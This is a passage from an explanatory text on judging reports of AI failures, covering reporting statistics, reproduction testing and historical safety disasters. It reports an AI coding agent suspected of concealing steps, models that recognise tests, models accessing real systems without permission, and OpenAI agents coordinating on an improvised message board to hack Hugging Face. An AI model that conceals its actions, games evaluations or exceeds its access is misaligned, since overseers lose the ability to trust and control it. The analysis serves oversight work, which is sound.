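Counts can also rise while a product becomes safer. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of conversations in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which people sought support with such thoughts rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

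These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and after allowing for uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew. The total still matters, since 4 million bad conversations are worse than 2.4 million. A regulator should use the total to decide how many people need help and the share to decide whether the newer models are safer to use.

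### Comparing proportions among reports

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a medicine, so they use a method that doesn't need that number, called disproportionality analysis. They check whether a particular complaint makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all the others. Suppose an organisation has collected 11,000 complaints about AI models and wants to know whether people complain unusually often that one of them, Model X, conceals what it does.

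| | Reports that mention concealment | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 (*a*) | 970 (*b*) | 1,000 |
| All other models | 100 (*c*) | 9,900 (*d*) | 10,000 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds that a report on Model X mentions concealment by the same odds for the other models:

reporting odds ratio = (*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *d*) = (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (100 ÷ 9,900) ≈ 3.1

A ratio of 1 would mean that concealment was equally common in both sets of reports. Analysts usually call a result a signal if there are at least three reports and the whole 95% confidence interval is above 1 (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*). The interval here runs from about 2.0 to 4.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation and someone should read the 30 reports.

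The ratio doesn't show that Model X conceals its actions three times as often as other models. Suppose people used Model X for 10 million sessions and all the other models combined for another 10 million. Model X would then have 3 reports of concealment per million sessions, compared with 10 for the others.

Changes in unrelated complaints can also move the ratio. If the developer made Model X faster and 500 complaints about its speed disappeared, the ratio would double to 6.3 with the same 30 reports of concealment. If a bad week of crashes added 4,000 complaints, the ratio would fall to 0.6. Cutroneo and colleagues call the second effect "masking", and it is one reason they warn against treating the absence of a signal as evidence of safety.

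The result also depends on which systems Model X is compared with. A chatbot that only answers questions has few actions to conceal, so any coding agent may look bad when compared with a database full of chatbots. Comparing Model X only with other coding agents seems fairer, but the signal will disappear if they all conceal things. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. The signal can vanish when analysts compare the drug only with other cancer drugs, because many of those also harm the heart. They recommend starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

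The overseer also cannot use 3.1 as a likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, because that number only compares complaints about different models. Cutroneo and colleagues say that disproportionality cannot establish a cause, measure a risk or rank products by safety. They treat it as a first screening step, before someone reads the individual reports.

### Missing reports and sudden surges

Most people who experience a problem never report it. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers actively searched for side effects and then checked how many had reached official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% had not been reported. For serious reactions, the median unreported share was lower in general practice, at 80%, but still 95% in hospitals.

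A count of reports is hard to correct for underreporting, because the rate varies widely. If 94% of cases go unreported, each report represents about 17 cases. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so a report could easily represent anywhere from 6 cases to 50. Differences in reporting can also look like differences in safety. If the users of one AI model report 18% of its faults and the users of another report 2%, the first will have nine times as many complaints even if the two are equally faulty. Underreporting also doesn't make the existing reports more accurate, since a database can omit most real problems and still contain many false alarms.

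Publicity can change the reporting rate quickly. In 2017, New Zealand's government drug-buying agency moved about 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the side-effect reports that followed. There were 6 a month before any media coverage, and about 79 a month in the four months when television news covered patients' complaints. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which patients had described on air, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

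MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to, or blame a medicine for symptoms they would have had anyway. The patients had been taking the new version for months by then, so the switch can't easily explain the timing. But this doesn't prove that the reports were false, because people with real symptoms may also have learned from the television coverage that they could report them.

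*Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* (Dew, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) makes that argument about an earlier surge in New Zealand, over a reformulated thyroid drug that experts had judged equivalent to the old one. It argues that patients normally report very little, and that media coverage brought out reports that had been missing all along. A Dutch case shows that a surge can have a physical cause. When a shortage forced patients to change brands of thyroid drug, reports of symptoms rose. Blood tests showed signs of overdosing in 24% to 63% of those who had switched at the same dose, according to *Hypothyroidism*, a review of why such symptoms are hard to explain. The Dutch researchers could settle the question because media coverage doesn't affect blood test results.

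Publicity doesn't always cause a surge in reports. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) compared reporting before and after official FDA safety alerts, using dates 15 months earlier as "sham alerts" for a control. Among 43 drugs that allowed this comparison, reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. Four of the five researchers worked for a company that analysed FDA reports, so they had some interest in finding the data reliable. A technical notice to doctors is also very different from patients describing their suffering on the evening news.

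For an AI system, the effect of publicity probably depends on what people learn from it. A post saying "this agent is hiding things from you" makes readers suspicious, so their later reports are weaker evidence. But if a post explains how to compare the test folder before and after a session, later reports could be stronger evidence than the first report, because readers would find real changes they had missed and could rule out imaginary ones. So the overseer shouldn't discount every report that follows a famous one. For example, the complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 were right even though they came in a wave.

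### What incident databases and user posts can support

Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on the news, so they miss some cases and contain many reports of the same event. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) worked with 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database that described 815 incidents, an average of almost five reports each. In one incident, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline mentions 54 Amazon workers treated and another mentions 24 sent to hospital, so someone skimming the headlines could easily count two accidents. Human editors decide which reports describe the same incident, and Russo and colleagues tested software that suggests likely matches to the editors.

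Cleaning up the data can greatly change the apparent trend. For their study of self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent increase of almost tenfold. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. That change is too small to show much about a trend, and the database missed nearly all of the 4 million bad conversations they estimated for 2025.

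These databases can still show that a kind of failure has happened at least once, and how it happened. A count free of duplicates and false reports also gives a minimum for the true number. The databases cover sudden, dramatic harm reported in English better than slow or private harm. An overseer who finds three reports of coding agents deleting tests knows what to look for, but can't use the reports to estimate how often agents do it or whether one developer's agents are worse than another's.

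Collections of user posts are faster and much larger, but news coverage strongly affects them. In 2017, a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox went on sale in France amid widespread media coverage. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of all those collected in France that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, which describes software for finding side effects in patients' posts. A surge of this size can distort comparisons between other drugs and the rest of the database.

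Posts about AI models have similar problems, and a popular complaint can appear thousands of times as people copy it. But if complaints start within hours of an update and before any news coverage, the update is a more likely cause than publicity. Posts sometimes include the prompt, the model version and a screenshot, which give the developer something to test. The developer can also compare complaints per session before and after the update, while an outsider who has only the posts has to ask for the session counts.

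## Trying to reproduce an incident, and what failure to do so shows

After five complaints that share an origin, the overseer puts the probability that the coding agent conceals steps once in every 1,000 tasks at 11%. More complaints of the same kind would add little. Reproduction, which means making the behaviour happen again under known conditions, could settle the question with a single confirmed case, which people could then study. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the agent conceals nothing, that nobody tried often enough, or that the attempt left out whatever triggers the behaviour.

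### Rebuilding the session

The investigator begins by restoring everything that could have affected the original session. This includes the model version, the text the model had read, any memory it kept from earlier sessions, its tools and permissions, settings such as how long it reasons, the software around it, and the servers it runs on.

The next step is to run the session many times, because models choose their words partly at random and can act differently from the same starting point. Anthropic did this after the 2026 incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. One internal model had realised that its target was a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the session from that moment, the model backed off in only about 5.5% of the reruns, so the original transcript alone would have given too favourable an impression of it.

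Once the investigator knows how often the behaviour occurs, the last step is to change one condition at a time. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. Anthropic replayed parts of the session with small edits and counted how often the model still accessed the company's system.

| Edit to the transcript | Reruns in which the model accessed the real system |
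|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | 67% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model's behaviour seems to have depended on whether it thought it had permission, and hardly at all on whether the target was real. If the researchers had added the record and the banner together, they could not have told which one mattered. Edited transcripts never match the original environment perfectly, though, and a rerun that starts halfway through carries over whatever the model had already done. The position of a sentence can also affect the result. Claude Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

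Nobody can replay the coding agent's session because the test machine erased it. The overseer has to rebuild it from the tester's account: a date-handling bug, an instruction to run the tests, and permission to change any file. After each run, a simple program can compare the agent's final message with the test folder and the list of commands.

Varying the conditions can save a lot of work. Suppose the agent conceals steps in 5% of tasks where an honest fix is very hard, and almost never otherwise. If the overseer runs 20 kinds of task 100 times each, and one kind is that hard, the overseer has over a 99% chance of catching the agent at least once. The overseer would probably find nothing by running one easy task 2,000 times.

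### How many clean runs are enough

A clean run is one in which the behaviour does not appear. If the behaviour has probability *p* of appearing in each run, a run is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the investigator needs enough runs to bring the chance of never seeing it, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, down to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. A behaviour that appears once in 1,000 tasks therefore takes about 3,000 runs.

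Suppose the overseer has time for 2,000 runs and all of them are clean. If the agent conceals steps once in 1,000 tasks, the chance of this result is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%. If it conceals nothing, the chance is 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.135, which lowers the odds that the agent conceals steps from 6.2 to 49 (about 11%) to about 0.84 to 49 (1.7%).

The same rule can be used in reverse to put an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not occurred, as doctors do for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, cites the statistician Hanley's rule that if none of *n* patients had the complication, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3 in *n*. A surgeon with 30 uneventful operations can rule out only a complication rate above about 10%. Likewise, 2,000 clean runs rule out a rate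 above about 1 in 667, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 is still possible.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such an upper limit as a cautious estimate of the true rate can backfire when the number goes into a later decision, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". After 2,000 runs with no concealment, an overseer who did this would assume that the agent conceals something once in 667 tasks, which is a higher rate than in the original claim. The overseer can avoid this by using Bayes' rule to combine the test results with the evidence from before the tests.

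The 1.7% also depends on the checking program catching every concealment. If it catches only half, the chance of detecting one in a given run is 1 in 2,000, and the posterior after 2,000 clean runs is 4.5%. The overseer can measure the share it catches by planting false closing messages and counting how many the program finds.

### When the tests could not have shown the problem

A bigger assumption is that the rebuilt sessions would provoke the behaviour. The agent may conceal steps only in long projects, or only when a person is typing. Suppose that, if the agent does conceal steps, there is a 50% chance that these tests could never show it. The probability of 2,000 clean runs from a concealing agent is then the average of 100% and 13.5%, or about 57%. The posterior probability of concealment is 6.7%, four times the previous figure and slightly higher than after the first tester's report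 alone.

| Clean runs | If the tests would provoke it | If there is a 10% chance that they could not | If there is a 50% chance that they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.1% | 7.6% | 9.3% |
| 2,000 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | Below 0.001% | 1.3% | 6.0% |

In the last column, even a million clean runs would leave the probability at 6.0%. The overseer could lower it from 6.7% to 6.0% by running five times as many tests. With the same 2,000 runs, the overseer could lower it to 2.7% by making the tests realistic enough to reduce the doubt about them from 50% to 10%. That doubt often determines the conclusion, but people tend to leave it out because the number of runs is much easier to report.

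The planted messages show only that the program can recognise concealment when it happens, which does not help here. Logs from ordinary work are more useful. The overseer switched on full logging after the first report, and those sessions contain real projects, real users and interruptions that nobody would think to simulate. The logs are slower to collect and harder to check, but they record real use.

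### Models that recognise tests

Another reason to doubt a failed reproduction is that AI models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and real sessions and asked which were tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six models and found that all of them represented test prompts and real ones differently.

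A model that recognises a test may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing it does will have real consequences. Anthropic faced the second possibility when it rebuilt its security incidents as simulations. In 150 runs of one scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, but every time, its reasoning treated at least part of the scenario as fake. Anthropic could not remove this problem, because the scenario was in fact a simulation. The company's tests before release had instead understated the risk, and had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. None of them had given the model a task with no permitted solution in a setting that looked partly real and partly simulated.

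However, a model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, so the absence of such a remark is weak evidence that it did not.

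One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That seems better than reporting a clean result that readers will take at face value, but an overseer with a launch date still has to decide whether to deploy. Developers can do more than outside evaluators because they can adjust a model's internal workings. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then used such adjustments to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. A hospital or a regulator rarely has the access this requires.

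Test recognition is a weaker explanation than it first appears for the failure to reproduce the coding agent's reported concealment. The tester was also testing the agent, so if she did see concealment, the agent conceals things in at least one kind of test. But a person working at a terminal looks quite different from 2,000 automated runs. The even chance in the calculation is a guess, and the overseer should record it as one.

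### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and how AECL repeatedly concluded that its machine could not have caused them.

In July 1985, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, felt a burning shock while the display read "no dose". AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a small switch that tracked the position of a turntable inside the machine, so it improved the position sensing and told hospitals that safety had increased by a factor of at least 100,000. Yet in its final report to the US regulator, AECL admitted that it could not "be firm on the exact cause". Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably the software.

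That December, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment. The hospital suspected the slotted trays that shape the beam, but someone had already thrown hers away. Staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL sent the hospital two pages of reasons why the machine could not be responsible and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that AECL's safety improvements had kept the staff from believing it was an overdose. Those improvements were meant to repair a fault that nobody had reproduced.

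In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she needed "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine stopped, showed the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose that was far too low. It often paused for trivial reasons, so she resumed the treatment. The patient had received a massive overdose and died five months later. Engineers from AECL tested the machine for a day without producing Malfunction 54, and one of them reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital had an outside firm look for an electrical fault. The firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. On April 11, the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died three weeks later.

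The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked through the session with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They eventually found that the fault depended on how fast she typed. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to reproduce the fault at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce it until Hager told him that typing speed mattered.

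The software set the beam for the mode the operator first typed, and the magnets took about eight seconds to adjust. If she corrected the mode from X-ray to electron during that time, this part of the software did not detect the change and left the beam at X-ray strength, about 100 times what electron treatment needs. Another part did detect it and moved the equipment for electrons into place. AECL measured the resulting dose at 25,000 rads, when a typical treatment was around 200.

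*p* was zero for an engineer typing at a careful pace, so a thousand more days of testing would have found nothing. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident, but this was weak evidence too. By the rule of three, it ruled out only an accident rate above about one patient in 170.

Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found the same bug in an older model, the Therac-20, though he also failed to reproduce it at first. Then he noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. The students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, so they unintentionally varied the conditions far more than an experienced operator would. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate circuits prevented the beam from turning on.

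Another patient in Yakima received an overdose in January 1987, after one cause had already been found. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it turned up did not make the machine safe, and they credit users more than the manufacturer with finding the faults. The Therac-25 is an extreme case, remembered because it went so badly, so it can't show how often a fault that nobody can reproduce is real. It does show that a confident "we could not reproduce it" can be almost worthless as evidence when nobody knows which conditions matter.

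### Anthropic's quality postmortems

In August 2025, users began complaining, correctly, that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the model. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, remarks that complaints of this kind are often unfounded.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests, so someone sending random requests would have needed about 375 for a 95% chance of hitting it once. On Google Cloud, where the bug misrouted fewer than 0.0004% of requests, they would have needed at least 750,000. An investigator using the right model and prompt but the wrong platform would have had almost no chance of reproducing the bug.

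Requests were also not independent. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, that user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others saw nothing unusual. Hundreds of clean runs by a tester on a healthy server could therefore have been little more informative than one. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour the bug affected 16% of requests.

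Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The last one sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word. With this bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the problem could disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not captured what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the change made that day. Comparing a list of recent changes with a graph of complaints might have saved some time, and is probably the first thing to do when reports surge.

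Anthropic never reproduced the dropped-word bug on Sonnet 4. It still removed the suspect code from that model, because it had confirmed the bug on a smaller model and a rollback was easy. This is a good example of acting on a report that is still unexplained. Unlike AECL, Anthropic did not present the step as proof that it had found the cause.

The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 went much the same way. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the new instruction to write briefly. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the model's standing instructions to see what each one did, ran a wider set of evaluations, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. It promised to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get. The company had already promised better evaluations after the 2025 bugs, which suggests that it is hard to test for a decline nobody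 has defined yet.

Users supplied much of the evidence. According to LeadDev, one user, Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the tool had shifted from reading files before acting to editing them straight away. She could detect this change only by comparing many sessions, and the session files did not show its cause. Anthropic said that users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find and fix the problems.

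### When to stop, and how to file what remains unexplained

Before testing, the overseer should decide how many runs to make, which conditions to vary and what will count as a reproduction. Otherwise someone who wants the agent released can stop after the first clean batch, while someone who distrusts it can keep going until a summary looks odd, which will probably happen within thousands of runs even if the agent is honest.

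It makes sense to stop testing when no likely result would change the decision. If there is an even chance that the tests cannot reveal the problem, another 8,000 clean runs would lower the probability that the agent conceals steps from 6.7% to 6.0%. If the overseer would act differently only below 5%, those runs are not worth doing, and it would be better to make the tests more realistic or examine the logs from ordinary work. If neither is possible in time, the overseer has to decide with the probability still at about 7%.

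A plausible cause, such as the one AECL had in Hamilton, is not a good enough reason to stop investigating. Investigators can be much more confident in a cause when they can use it to turn the behaviour on and off, as Hager could by typing faster or slower.

A report that survives all this without an explanation should stay in the records as unexplained. "No fault found" is easy to misread as "no fault". The entry for the coding agent might look like this:

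| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Unexplained: neither confirmed nor shown to be false |
| Tests | 2,000 runs of rebuilt tasks on the current test build, with all files and commands checked against the closing message |
| Result | No concealment |
| Not tested | Long projects, sessions left idle, sessions with a person typing |
| Probability | About 7%, or about 2% if the tests would have provoked the behaviour |
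| Main assumption | An even chance that the tests could not provoke it, which is a guess |
| Precautions | Full logging, adopted without knowing the cause |
| Reopen if | A new report gives a detail that can be checked, the logs show a missing step, or someone finds a bug that would explain the session |

The last row is useful only if people can search the file. After identifying the dropped-word bug elsewhere, Anthropic found user reports about another model, Claude Opus 3, that fitted it. AECL's staff, by contrast, reportedly told the hospital in Tyler that they knew of no overdoses, although the company had already heard about the incidents at Hamilton and Yakima. When someone asks whether an incident has happened before, the answer should include unexplained incidents.

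## What it has cost to ignore warnings and to act on false ones

The file on the coding agent is now marked "unexplained", with a probability of about 7% that the agent conceals steps. If the overseer leaves the agent in use, they risk letting a real problem continue, but withdrawing it would probably be unnecessary. Organisations have many times ignored real warnings and acted on false ones, and a few have done both with the same product.

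### The signals before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on a message board they had improvised and about 700 had joined the attack.

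OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using a message board and reaching into the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
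| July 5 | An outage led responders to agents that had taken control of a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline, closed the holes they knew of and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Staff stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in at Hugging Face began around July 11, four days after testing resumed. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether its data was safe. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered soon afterwards that it was responsible for the attack.

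By late June these warnings were no longer vague, because responders had logs and had traced the activity to one test. But the people deciding whether to restart the tests in July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May and June. They treated the outage as a security fault and repaired it. The repair happened to wipe the message board, and the agents had built a new one by July 8. As with the Therac-25, people fixed a fault and assumed that they had removed the danger.

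OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it escalated early warnings poorly and that some "should have triggered an earlier response". In its technical report, published the same day, the company says only that they "could have" triggered one. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had failed to act on several signs.

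Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for most of this history. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, and their remit did not include its handling of the incident. The period they could examine began on June 26, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) objected that the company had chosen both the investigators and what they saw. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) also challenged OpenAI in a letter over the limits on the audit.

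The incident disrupted OpenAI's model development. OpenAI shut down the internal model behind most of the attack, paused part of the training of models it meant to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the slowdown may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Hugging Face also had losses, and its chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build better defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

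Stopping one test on June 27 would have done very little harm compared with the disaster. But staff who stopped for this alert would also have stopped for every other alert that looked as serious, so a fair comparison weighs the disaster against all of those pauses.

### Years of security warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees had warned about a different kind of security problem since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised their concerns with senior leaders and the board. The staff thought that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's secrets fairly easily. Anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees concluded that management cared more about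 keeping pace with competitors than about security.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Several former employees said they were not surprised, but the charge only partly fits their warnings. Restricting access to code would not have kept a recorder out of a meeting room. However, prosecutors also say the engineer used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel and meetings, which is closer to what the staff had feared.

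OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job", and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including the numerical values that make up its models, outside the shared code. One of AsiaOne's sources said that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. That could mean that the employees had been right, or that the Hugging Face incident had changed what the company needed, and five people's recollections of old arguments aren't enough to determine which.

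### The Post Office Horizon system

The UK Post Office ignored its users' reports for much longer. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches soon complained that Horizon showed shortfalls in their accounts. The Post Office told them to make up the difference, and it prosecuted more than 700 people between 2000 and 2014. Many went bankrupt, and some went to prison.

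Most of the complaints were vague warnings. Subpostmasters could see that the figures looked wrong but not why, and they had no access to the data that would have shown the cause. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

Many subpostmasters remember the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem, which kept each complaint weak. If the prior for a serious fault was 1% and each independent complaint had a likelihood ratio of 3, six complaints would have raised the probability to 88%. The true figure would have been lower, because people steal and miscount, so even a perfect system would have produced some disputes across more than 11,000 branches. But the growing number of similar complaints was surely enough to justify checking the software.

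In 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, that had affected about 60 branches. They wrote that branches might blame Horizon for other losses if they heard about the bug, and that it could affect court cases. That November, a court sent Seema Misra, a pregnant subpostmaster who had blamed Horizon for her losses, to prison for theft.

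*Computer Weekly* published seven subpostmasters' stories about Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, in 2009. A judge ruled that the early versions were unreliable ten years later, after 555 subpostmasters had sued. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024. In the first volume of the public inquiry's report (2025), its chair, Wyn Williams, wrote that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. By then the government had paid about £1 billion in compensation.

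Horizon was both a case of ignored warnings, as people usually describe it, and a long series of false alarms. Every false shortfall was in effect an alert that someone might be stealing, and the Post Office acted on those alerts with the most severe response it had. It required almost no evidence that the software was right, but an impossible amount from the people who used it. An overseer who trusts a monitoring system over the staff who doubt it could easily do the same.

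### The normalisation of deviance

People can also see a problem clearly and get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing the seven people on board, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold and let hot gas escape from a booster rocket.

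The O-rings were designed so that gas would never damage them. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they studied it, judged the risk acceptable and carried on. The next flights returned safely, so the engineers came to see a little damage as normal, and worse damage later seemed only slightly beyond what they had already accepted. Vaughan found that the staff had mostly followed the rules and that nobody had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The process is hard to notice from inside because each decision seems reasonable compared with the previous one. It probably helps to compare each new anomaly with the original limits, and to write down beforehand what would be bad enough to stop for.

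The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA wanted figures. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he could not quantify his concern and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Morton Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

The flight data would have supported Boisjoly's vague warning. In the discussion that evening, people looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no obvious link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. Someone could have made the warning specific that same night by including the undamaged flights.

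Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Its staff were used to models that cheat on tests, and the company describes most such cheating as simple shortcuts. A responder who expects agents to cheat could see a message board as another example of this. This is a guess about what the on-call staff were thinking, and it explains only part of what happened. NASA's engineers had discussed the O-rings for years, while the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage had not heard about the message board.

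### Hindsight and the missing count

All of these signals look obvious once we know that disaster followed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. People told that the Gurkhas had won also rated a Gurkha victory much more likely than the uninformed group did. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they had not known the outcome, but knowing it still influenced their answers.

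Hindsight affects judgements of blame too. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Among others who read the same evidence but were also told that a flood had followed, 57% thought the city had been negligent. Warning people about hindsight bias made no real difference. A regulator who reviews a developer's decision after an accident is likely to judge the developer too harshly, even when trying to be fair.

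The best correction would be a count of similar alerts that weren't followed by a break-in. Suppose OpenAI's security staff see 500 alerts a year as serious as the one on June 27, and one of them comes before a break-in. Letting the test continue would then be the right decision 99.8% of the time. If there were only five such alerts a year, and one still came before a break-in, letting the test continue would be reckless. The published accounts describe the alerts that came before the attack, so we can't tell from them which number is closer to the truth.

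The June decision looks poor even by the standards of the time, because responders had already confirmed that the agents were communicating through an unauthorised channel. The restart on July 7 is harder to defend. Staff had just found that agents had taken over an internal service, which can't have been routine, and they resumed testing within two days without understanding why the agents had done it.

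OpenAI has since changed its default response to the most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test in June if the alert had counted as severe enough. How much the rule disrupts work will depend on how many severe alerts are false. It could also backfire if tired staff learn to declare alerts false just before the deadline.

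Hindsight can also distort judgments of monitoring software. OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the company also says it used lessons from the incident to improve the monitoring's detection of this kind of behaviour. A monitor built with knowledge of an attack ought to detect that attack, so the result is little evidence of whether it will catch the next one or how often it will raise false alarms.

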